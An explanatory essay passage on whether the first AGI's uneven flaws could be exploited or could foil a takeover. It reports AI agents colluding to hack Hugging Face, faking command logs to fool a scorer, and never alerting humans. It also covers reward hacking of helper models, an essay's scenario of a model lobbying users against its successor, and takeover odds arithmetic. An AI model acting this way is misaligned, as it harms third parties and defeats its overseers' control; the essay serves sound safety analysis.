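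An agent may also not regard its flaw as an error. The causal agent in the money pump can correctly predict that it will lose a dollar, but by its own rule it is still choosing the better box. The proof is about biased predictions, so it does not rule out an agent that predicts accurately but acts on its predictions in a faulty way.

Developers might even create a gap in a system's abilities on purpose. Yudkowsky has discussed a system that could invent its own nanotechnology but whose makers had forbidden it to model human minds in detail, so that it would be less able to manipulate people. Such a system could be superhuman at engineering and still misjudge people in ways they could predict.

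### Better on average, or in every case

The second premise can mean two things. If it means that a superintelligence is better than humans at predicting every one of its errors, the conclusion follows, but the premise already contains most of what the proof is supposed to establish. If it means that a superintelligence is only better on average, humans might still notice an error that it misses.

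Suppose a system has 1,000 kinds of flaw and can foresee 990 of them, while humans can foresee only 20. If the humans' 20 are a random selection, there is about an 18% chance that they include at least one of the 10 the system missed. The real chance may be lower, because flaws that humans can spot are probably easy for a superintelligence to spot too. It could also be higher if the system and its own tests miss the same flaws.

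Humans may also have information the superintelligence lacks. Yudkowsky's claim about the stock market is limited to public information. An executive who knows about a secret merger can predict a jump in the share price without being cleverer than the market. A defender who has planted a decoy likewise knows something the intruder does not. Even an excellent reasoner will sometimes make predictable mistakes if its opponents control what it sees, though it can reduce the damage by being suspicious of that evidence.

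### Attackers who search later

The proof compares what humans and a superintelligence know at the same moment. In a real attack, opponents may be able to search for a flaw after the developers have finished the system, as KataGo's attackers did.

A superintelligence could search for its own weaknesses first, which would help a lot if attackers had to search at random. If it tried 100 million random inputs without a failure, its failure rate on such inputs would very probably be below three in 100 million. Attackers who tried a million more would then have at most about a 3% chance of finding a failure. But the adversary program that attacked the Go program KataGo used the results of each game to guide its search, so it reached positions that almost never occur in ordinary play.

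KataGo's attackers also had help from an AI. A system could be efficient relative to unaided humans but not relative to humans with a specialized program. Such a program need not be more intelligent than its target, since the adversary that beat KataGo lost to amateurs. Yudkowsky requires an efficient agent's model of the world to be at least as accurate as that of any human institution. If that includes institutions with their own AI, the standard becomes harder to meet as AI improves.

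A superintelligence might defend itself by continuing to learn. An attack that took weeks to develop could then be out of date by the time it was ready.

Current AI systems are not very good at accumulating skills over time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop, said that they had no way to do this as humans and animals do. Software that stores a model's notes and reasoning has since partly made up for this. A superintelligence would presumably have solved the problem, since learning is itself a cognitive task.

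Retraining is not a complete defense. A system cannot practice against an attack that neither it nor anyone else has thought of, and if the first attack is decisive, it may not get to learn from it. Retraining can also introduce a new flaw, as the first repair to KataGo did. But attacking a system that retrains is still much harder than attacking a program that stays the same, because the attackers would have to find a flaw, keep it secret and use it before the system happened to change in a way that removed it.

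### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, questioned on Arbital how much efficiency matters. He took it to mean roughly "smarter in every way", whereas most arguments about superintelligence concern systems smarter than humans in some ways. He argued that losing the last human advantage would not fundamentally change the safety problem or the economic value of AI. He also thought that assuming an AI is smarter in every way made the safety problem easier, and that it was better to look for methods that work across a wide range of abilities.

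A reply to Christiano accepted that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defended it as a quick check on people's predictions. If someone predicts that a paperclip-maximizing AI will follow a certain plan, and another person can see a plan that would make more paperclips, the prediction is probably wrong. Similarly, a plan for defeating a superintelligence is unlikely to work if it depends on the superintelligence overlooking something obvious to a human after five minutes' thought.

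Christiano named one measure for which the threshold of being better than people at everything is fundamental, "how hard it is for humans to do anything useful". Exploiting an AI's weaknesses is one of the things humans might want to do. Christiano may be right about safety in general, because an AI that is still worse than people at one task could be as dangerous as one that is better at everything. But that one task could give the AI's opponents a chance they would not otherwise have.

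### If general intelligence is all or nothing

Some people expect AI to pass through the uneven stage very quickly, or to skip it. The 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a system either has general intelligence or does not. It compares this with Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short of Turing completeness cannot do everything that a Turing-complete machine can, however fast it runs.

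On this view, a general mind can form new concepts for any situation and immediately use them to plan. For example, someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe could relearn the rules, think for an hour and then, without a practice game, easily beat an opponent who moved at random. The essay claims that the language models of the time could only fill in patterns learned in training, though they had learned so many that this was hard to notice.

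If so, we could learn little about a mature AGI from the weaknesses of such models, because it could replace a faulty pattern with a new one. The first AGI might still have most of its predecessors' weaknesses if it resembled the weak AGI the essay describes, in which the general part has little computing power and the old patterns usually override it. But this weak stage might never happen if developers added the missing ingredient to a model that already had far more computing power than it needed. The first AGI would then be strongly superintelligent almost at once.

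The essay treats humans as fully general but says that they cannot rewrite some parts of their own minds, and that instincts can overrule their conscious decisions. So even the essay does not suggest that general intelligence automatically fixes everything else in a mind.

One commenter replied that there is no such threshold ahead. Even very simple systems can be Turing complete, and ordinary computers have been for decades. In the commenter's view, humans surpassed other animals because language and culture let them accumulate better ideas, not because their brains gained a special new ability. Playing strategic games and making art were once thought to require general intelligence, but turned out to be possible without it. On this account, AI's weaknesses would disappear gradually and at different times.

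The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles resemble the example of the forgotten game, except that nobody explains the rules. The sudden jump in scores looks like a threshold being crossed, although better software accounted for some of it. But GPT-6 Astra, the model that mastered the puzzles, still often guesses when it does not know an answer. Even if it did cross a threshold, it still has other weaknesses.

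### Limits that no mind can escape

A superintelligence would still have limits. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) discuss chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. More than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations predict the weather less accurately than historical averages for the same place.

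Being more intelligent or having better instruments helps surprisingly little. If the uncertainty starts at u and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

u × 2^(t/d)

If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend a useful forecast by only about ten days, and measurements a million times as precise by about 20. Quantum effects also prevent anyone from eliminating the initial uncertainty.

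Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over a long period, though it could still learn what they usually do.

These limits are different from exploitable weaknesses. A superintelligence's temperature forecast for a day next month could easily be wrong, but its opponents would not know whether the forecast was too warm or too cold.

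These limits could still help a superintelligence's opponents by reducing the advantage of greater intelligence. A superintelligence could not beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, because people can already play it perfectly. Choosing at random makes a player of rock, paper, scissors impossible to exploit, and guards could likewise randomize their patrols to protect against an AI that tried to predict them. But few real conflicts are this simple, and a superintelligence would have good reason to compete in more complex ones.

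### Whether AI research would close the gaps

An AI that can find and repair its own weaknesses does not have to be efficient from the start. In her talk, Toner describes people who expect AI's unevenness to disappear once it can automate AI research, because it can then research how to improve whatever it is bad at.

AI already does much of this work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully on its own.

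Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how much AI had contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation, so the two could have made the same mistakes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

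Models have also become good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems and had a separate AI write the code and run the experiments. It compared how much computing the models and the experts needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

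An attempt at one of the research problems cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5, compared with $9,123 for an expert. At these prices, a company could afford to have the model look for rare flaws that would not be worth paying an expert to find. The problems included making models resist adversarial prompts, and this kind of research would remove exploitable weaknesses.

However, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that could be scored quickly and reliably. When they hid the scoring method for four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' efficiency. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts knew how their work would be scored. The models' efficiency relative to the experts also varied enormously between problems, so their research ability is itself jagged.

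Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the models' experiments that they classified. The experiments mostly adjusted or combined known methods. This may matter if fixing some weaknesses requires a new idea, but the experts' final entries contained no new ideas either.

Models do worse when the only standard is expert judgment. Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to compare 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with their choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, compared with about 50% for guessing. A commenter on *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?* doubts that training a model to do well on one test like this would make it good at others, because if that were easy, models would probably be much stronger already.

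These results fit Toner's view that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. The workshop report by Toner and colleagues also explains how the remaining work could hold everything else back. If AI does a fraction p of the research s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, research as a whole becomes only about nine times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time, research would be only ten times as fast. Some of the remaining work may be impossible to speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic said even a self-improving AI could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use. Similarly, checking whether an AI can run a real business for a year may take a year.

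Other people at the workshop expected AI to learn the slow tasks too, so that the bottlenecks would soon disappear. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that excelled at AI research would be good at much else. It might need a lot of new data or practical experience for each additional field, in which case automating research would leave large gaps. Toner and colleagues doubt that early evidence can settle these disputes, because each side can explain away results that seem to favor the other. For example, models' difficulty with a mouse and keyboard might be a lasting bottleneck or just a sign of poor software.

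Toner's argument holds even if the unevenness is temporary. She compares AI progress to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the temperature eventually evens out but intense hot and cold patches last well into the process. AI could therefore eventually become better than people at everything but still have large gaps while the first AGI was in use. That period may be short. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

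Exploitable weaknesses may disappear faster than other shortcomings because a computer can often check whether an attack has worked. AI can therefore practice making and stopping attacks much as it practices mathematics. But no test can show that no attacks remain, and repeated practice like this did not make KataGo safe. An AI that looked for flaws in its successor might also share the successor's blind spots. AI research would probably remove most of the weaknesses that AI attackers could find, so human opponents would have to rely on flaws that those attackers missed or on information that the system did not have.

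## Whether its flaws would stop a hostile first AGI

If a hostile AGI tried to seize power and badly misjudged one step, its plan might collapse even if no human had known about the flaw. In 2022, a physicist who writes as titotal started a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum by predicting that the first AGI would be a "buggy mess" and that its flaws would give humanity some protection.

### Two thresholds

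In *The bullseye framework*, titotal later summarized the argument that we should expect an AGI to have flaws, since all complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws. Its developers will fix the flaws that affect the work they built it to do, but they have less reason to look for others. For example, the world chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories, but they didn't harm his chess.

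Nobody builds an AI to conquer the world, so an AGI would probably have flaws that would hinder it in trying. A takeover would also take many different steps, and titotal thinks no mind could calculate all of them in advance. One such step is guessing a person's password on the first try from a record of their chats. In titotal's own field, exact calculations for even a few atoms would need more units of memory than there are atoms in the universe, so physicists use approximations and test them with experiments. An AI that had to experiment would take longer and make mistakes, and it might get noticed.

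The argument separates two thresholds of capability: the level at which an AI can escape from its developers and attempt a takeover, and the higher level at which it can succeed. If the second is far above the first, many AIs will be able to attempt a takeover but would fail, and some of them will try.

A failed attempt would be a warning shot, alerting people to the danger while they could still respond. In titotal's illustration, each AI at first has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over. Failed rebellions lead to safer designs, and the chance of friendliness rises to one in 1,000 and then to one in two. The chance of being able to take over stays at one in a billion because better security cancels out the gain in computing power. The illustration depends heavily on that last assumption. If the chance of being able to take over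 instead rose tenfold with each generation, it would be one in 1,000 after six generations.

When writing the summary, titotal also thought AGI was at least decades away. That estimate now looks much too long, and a shorter timeline leaves less time for repeated failures and repairs.

### The odds of a long plan

Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, and the AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 30 steps, it would be about 4%.

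This assumes the AI gets only one try at each step. With two tries at each, its chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and its chance of completing all ten rises to about 90%.

An AI can try again only if its first failure doesn't get it stopped. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, and c the chance that a failed try ends the whole plan. An AI that keeps trying until it succeeds or someone stops it completes a step with probability

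p ÷ [p + (1 − p)c]

Raising this to the tenth power gives its chance of completing the plan.

| Chance that each try succeeds | Every failure ends the plan | Half of failures end it | One in ten failures ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% | 39% |
| 90% | 35% | 58% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

An AI that fails half the time but rarely gets caught does slightly better than one that succeeds 90% of the time but is stopped by its first failure. People can therefore reduce an AI's chances of success by noticing its failures, even if they can't make it fail more often. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* makes a similar point about AI risk in general, arguing that the odds of an AI winning a conflict with humanity are not fixed and that making society more resilient might be easier than making every AI safe.

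Having several plans would also help the AI. If it had three independent plans, each with a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time. Critics in the 2022 debate also worried about AIs that had spread many copies of themselves, because people would have to contain every copy. If the copies succeeded or failed independently, their small chances of success would add up, as with repeated prompt injections.

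But copies of an AI share its flaws, so their results would not be independent. Retrying helps when a plan fails through bad luck, but not when it fails because of a false belief that the AI never questions. titotal gives the example of an AI that is virtually certain the Earth is flat. It would explain away new evidence with increasingly elaborate conspiracy theories, and a thousand copies would presumably do the same.

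### Whether a flawed AGI would wait

The gap between the two thresholds might not last long. Critics pointed out that Go programs went from beating some good players to clearly surpassing the best in a few months. titotal replied that Go programs improve so quickly because they can play against themselves at machine speed, whereas self-driving cars took much longer than expected because they must handle rare events on real roads. This reply is good for the parts of a takeover that require deceiving people over a long period, but less convincing for hacking, which an AI can practice on simulated networks.

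Critics also expected an AGI to know what it was bad at. If it could not do a backflip the first time it controlled a robot, for example, it could choose a plan that required no backflips or get someone to train it. titotal answered that an AGI could not avoid every task it might be bad at. It would have to run a secret worldwide conspiracy, for which no training data exists, and risk failing. Current systems also give some reason to doubt that an AGI would know its own limits. GPT-6.2 Astra often guesses when it lacks an answer, and KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win games it was about to lose.

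Developers would keep fixing bugs even if early versions failed, and some critics thought any version able to do much at all would already have few enough bugs to be dangerous. titotal replied that unfinished versions able to escape would come first, so they would be the first to attack. Developers would have tested even a finished product mainly on its intended work.

This reply assumes that a weak AI would attack instead of waiting. Most people who don't care about harming others still wait until they think they can get away with it, and a patient AI could do the same. titotal thinks that competition would make waiting risky, because a stronger AI with different goals might appear first. Let a be an AI's chance of winning now, b its chance of winning later, and s the chance that it will still be able to try later. Attacking now gives it the better chance if

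a > s × b

For example, a 10% chance of success now is better than a 60% chance later if the AI is only 15% likely to get the later opportunity, since 0.15 × 0.6 is 9%. An AI whose developers were about to replace it might be in this position. If it were 50% likely to get the later opportunity, it would do better to wait, since its overall chance would be 30%.

A commenter on *The bullseye framework* objected that an early attack would make little difference. If the AI correctly expects a hostile rival to take over soon, people will have very little time to act on the warning its attack gives them. If it expects obedient AIs to stop it, humanity was probably safe anyway. But in some cases between these two, people have several months, and the warning changes how they build or guard the next system.

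### Which flaws would matter

Companies will train AGIs in many of the abilities a takeover requires, even if they never train them to take over. In the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, one commenter gave strategic planning, cybersecurity, getting people to cooperate and running large organizations as examples. Another replied that an AI would have to be close to the best at all of these, which no human is. The first commenter answered that language models tend to improve at almost everything together, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

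titotal also expects specialists to beat generalists. The world's best triathlete would lose a relay race to a team made up of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. But a general AI could use specialist programs itself, as Nintil points out. It also would not need to be better than people at everything. Armies win wars without being superior in every respect, and an AI would likewise need only the right mix of abilities.

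Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, suggests that an AGI might surpass humans at engineering but still be worse at strategy, which might favor humans. Training would improve strategy less than engineering because, as Toner also argues, strategic decisions can take years to check. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to select people with good judgment, but it selected much less strongly for engineering skill, because once somebody had invented the spear, everyone else could copy it.

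Seth Herd replied that people learn strategy mostly from other people's successes and failures, and that an AI can read about these too. Lee agreed this could help, but thought it had limits, because people tend to tell unusual stories and leave out details that contradict their beliefs. Lee also accepted that an AGI might make up for poor intuition by thinking for much longer.

Even if Lee is right, a poor strategist could be dangerous. An AGI that could build self-replicating machines might win with a very simple strategy. It might also carelessly build a second AGI that was hostile and much better at strategy. Lee still thinks bad strategy would make it easier for developers to control an AGI that did not share their goals.

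The essay *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* argues that the first danger will come from systems well below superintelligence. An AGI that could not outwit humanity might still be able to bribe people into starting a nuclear war. Causing a disaster takes far fewer steps than taking over the world and staying in control. If a disaster took only two steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the AGI would succeed 81% of the time.

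This is compatible with much of what titotal believes. One of titotal's examples of a useful warning is a flawed AI that kills ten million people before anyone stops it. An AGI's flaws might therefore prevent humanity's extinction or permanent defeat, but not a catastrophe.

*Weak AGIs Kill Us First* also argues that a weak AGI might act desperately if it cannot ensure that a stronger successor will share its goals, because it then has reason to fear being replaced. The essay describes a scenario in which a model urges all its users to ask their politicians to stop the release of the next model, and calls this a "fire alarm". A commenter doubted that an assistant trained on separate tasks would refuse to help build a successor just because the successor's goals might differ.

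### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test rather than take power, but the attack is still the best available evidence of how a large group of flawed agents behaves when it pursues an ambitious plan against its developer's wishes.

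The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved this way.

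OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of the others, and began leaving them messages on July 8. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

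The agents worked together very well. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, others responded about an hour later by introducing cryptographic signatures.

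The agents also acted quickly. On July 10, one found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours.

### What the agents got wrong

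The attack resulted largely from a false belief. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had discovered how to work out the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI did not use this check, so the agents could have had a perfect score just by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check, and most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer.

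The mistake persisted among 1,200 agents because they passed it on to newcomers as a fact. The agents found nothing at Hugging Face that solved their problem, and one of the main coordinators seems to have lost interest.

The agents also made many smaller mistakes. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and then went ahead. Another agreed to test a way of restarting its own system and never came back. When their systems restarted unexpectedly, some agents announced a pattern on very little evidence and made a wrong prediction. After Hugging Face locked them out, one assumed the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover.

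Most of these failures did not stop the group. When Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots, they looked for other ways in, and when an agent crashed, the others warned each other not to repeat its experiment. This resembles the right-hand column of the table above, where a plan can survive many errors because few end it.

The attack slowed down partly by chance. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analyzed the attack largely with its own AI.

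OpenAI took longer to realize what had happened. Willison's timeline shows that after Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected it too. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized only then that its own agents were the attackers.

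The agents made little effort to hide from people. They worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained at least one faked command, but they did this to fool the automated scorer. They did not try to alter their written reasoning, where they openly discussed cheating. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) thinks they could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. A hostile AGI would have that motive, so people should not rely on it being as careless.

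The incident is also mixed evidence about using AIs to guard against other AIs. titotal hopes that a rogue AI might one day face 1,000 equally powerful safe ones. Hugging Face's AI helped its defenders, but the agents on the board were poor guards. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, and none of those agents did so. One agent recognized the attack as malicious and refused to take part, but it apparently didn't tell a human either.

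### Whether it served as a warning

OpenAI had already received smaller warnings. Its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. In late June, agents gained full control of the internal software store that they were also using to exchange messages, and on July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, investigated and installed a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and within about 20 hours agents were messaging each other again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

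The break-in led to larger changes. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects, alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it. OpenAI also found that its models can be more than 100 times less prone to break into infrastructure when they run with the software and instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT. So the incident served as a warning to OpenAI, roughly as titotal predicted, but only after earlier warnings had failed.

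The warning was hard to interpret because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Cotra doubts there will be another warning this clear. In the known cases of cheating from six months earlier, single agents had edited tests or looked at answers. Her impression is that the Hugging Face attack is more than halfway from those cases to a full takeover. She expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorized group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, until it controlled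 the company's research.

Warning shots protect people only if defenses against a takeover improve faster than AI does. The Astra models, released since July, can break into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but nobody has measured how much real defenses improved over the same months. Detailed reports of the attack are also public, so future models may learn what the agents did wrong, including how much their reasoning revealed to the people who later read it.

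## Weaknesses that add to the danger

An AGI's flaws might make a takeover attempt fail, but similar flaws could also harm people. Criminals could exploit an obedient AGI, and the models that developers use to train or check an AGI could also have flaws. A very capable system might lack judgment, and AI might become good at attack before defense.

### Turning an obedient AI against its owner

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with the help of one of the exchange's own AI tools. As Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, the FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies this.

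*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarizes Binance's investigation. In June, an engineer on the team that ran the exchange's wallets clicked on a malicious search ad and downloaded a fake version of a programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. During an interview, they got him to download a malware-infected coding assignment onto his work computer.

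On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it they broke into the computers of the first engineer and a third. The first engineer's computer held a credential for installing software on Binance's systems, which the attackers used nine days later to run a malicious script. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that by November 3 the thieves had lost about $2.85 billion, or 45% of their haul, to freezes and interceptions.

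The theft is limited evidence of flaws in AI, because the accounts of Binance's investigation describe no mistake by the model. The attackers were working from an employee's computer, so the tool may have followed instructions that appeared to come from an authorized user. Binance later rebuilt both the tool and the controls on access to it. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element in the attack and that none of the other steps required a model.

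If an AI has an exploitable weakness, criminals may be able to give it orders without using an employee's computer. For example, they could use prompt injection, which means hiding the orders in a document the AI reads.

People can be exploited too, as both engineers were, so replacing them with AI would not necessarily make a company easier to rob. But copies of a model share its flaws. If a trick works on one person in 100, attackers who try it on 100 employees can expect to fool one. If the company uses 100 copies of one model, the trick will probably fool either nearly all of them or nearly none. Attackers can also buy access to the same model and practice until they find a trick that works, which they can't do with an engineer.

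A company can limit the damage without fixing the flaw. In 이 (2026), *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a Korean lawyer argues that an AI that summarizes documents doesn't need to see every customer's data or send files to outside addresses. The lawyer says companies should separate permission to view something from permission to change it, and permission to write a message from permission to send it. This would work well for an AI with a narrow job, but an AGI that ran much of a company would need far more permissions to be useful.

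An AGI might also repair its own weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the safety research organization FAR.AI, argues that an exploitable AGI with good goals would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself. The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem of deliberate attacks before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will.

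These are subjective guesses, and the standard for success is low. The problem counts as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers can permanently cheat them out of 10% more in a trade. If nobody ever solves it, AI systems might constantly exploit each other, deter each other as nuclear powers do, or all agree to modify themselves so they don't attack.

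Making models' abilities more even would reduce the risk of hijacking if it raised their resistance to manipulation to the level of their other abilities. Improving their other weak abilities first could increase that risk, because owners would trust the models with more while they remained easy to fool.

### Helper models with flaws of their own

FAR.AI worries more about flaws in the models that developers use to make other models safe. Most proposals for aligning an AGI involve a helper model that trains or checks the main one. The helper is also a machine-learning system, so it probably has exploitable weaknesses. FAR.AI expects the main model to exploit them if it has the ability and an incentive. It also rates this risk for several alignment methods.

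| Method | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on scores from a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as AI debates | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Improving an imitator by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that only check the finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

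The incentive is high in the first two rows because the main model learns to improve the helper's verdict. Imitation gives it little incentive to fool anyone, but an imitator can't get much better than the people it copies.

An AI can exploit flaws in a learned reward model without planning any deception. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that happen to exploit a flaw.

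*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a reward model with excellent test results can still fail. The reward model is tested on the same kinds of answers it learned from, but training then shifts the main model toward other answers, some of which were rare or absent in the original data.

For example, suppose that 999 of every 1,000 answers deserve a score of 5 and get it. The other answer cites impressive but invented sources, so it deserves a 2 but gets a 10. The reward model's average error is only 8 ÷ 1,000 = 0.008 points. But a main model trained only to maximize the score would give answers with invented sources every time. Its score would rise from 5 to 10, while the true quality of its answers would fall from 5 to 2.

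To prevent this, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best-scoring policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score/β)

In the example, the penalty has the following effect.

| Penalty strength β | Share of flawed answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
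| None | 100% | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 13% | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |

A strong penalty almost eliminates the flawed answers, but it would have suppressed the rare answer just as much if that answer had deserved its 10. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) confirms that such penalties greatly reduce the problem but can make the final model worse.

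Experiments since 2023 partly support FAR.AI's argument. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about charts but rewarded only for using the right format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the original level, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Rewards that depended on the answer itself produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward. A format-only reward is far cruder than a learned reward model, so this is better evidence that models learn to exploit omissions in a reward than that carefully built helpers will fail.

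In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained a "Hacker" to find flaws in a fixed reward model and an "Auditor" to detect answers that exploited them, using the reward model's internal activity. A Hacker that had learned to cheat at coding also became more likely to flatter users, although nobody had rewarded it for flattery. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites similar experiments, in which models trained to cheat in minor ways also cheated in new ways and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated tasks.

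But the Auditor also worked outside the area it had trained on. When it reduced the reward for suspicious answers, it helped suppress several kinds of cheating. A helper may therefore not need to be flawless if another system can catch the main model exploiting it. The Auditor could have flaws too, and if its verdicts affect training, the main model will learn to get past it. FAR.AI warns that this can happen to some extent even with a tool used only for checking, for instance if developers change the training settings whenever a model fails the check.

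It is also unclear whether stronger models exploit their helpers more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews reports of models that exploited visible tests, stored answers or a test's timer. It draws no general conclusion about scale, because the models also differed in training and tasks. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that models can learn to think about the evaluator separately from the task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out how their test was scored did this.

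Making the helper's abilities more even would reduce this risk, because the helper would have fewer flaws to exploit. Doing this only for the main model could increase the risk, since the main model might get better at finding the helper's flaws.

### Strength without judgment

In Jewish folklore, a golem is a clay figure that comes to life and follows orders without understanding them. Morris and colleagues use the term "Golem Problem" for an AI that has superhuman ability in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Such a system might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences, and could cause great harm without being hostile or being attacked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed a similar mismatch. They were skilled hackers, but one of them barely waited for objections before taking a risky action.

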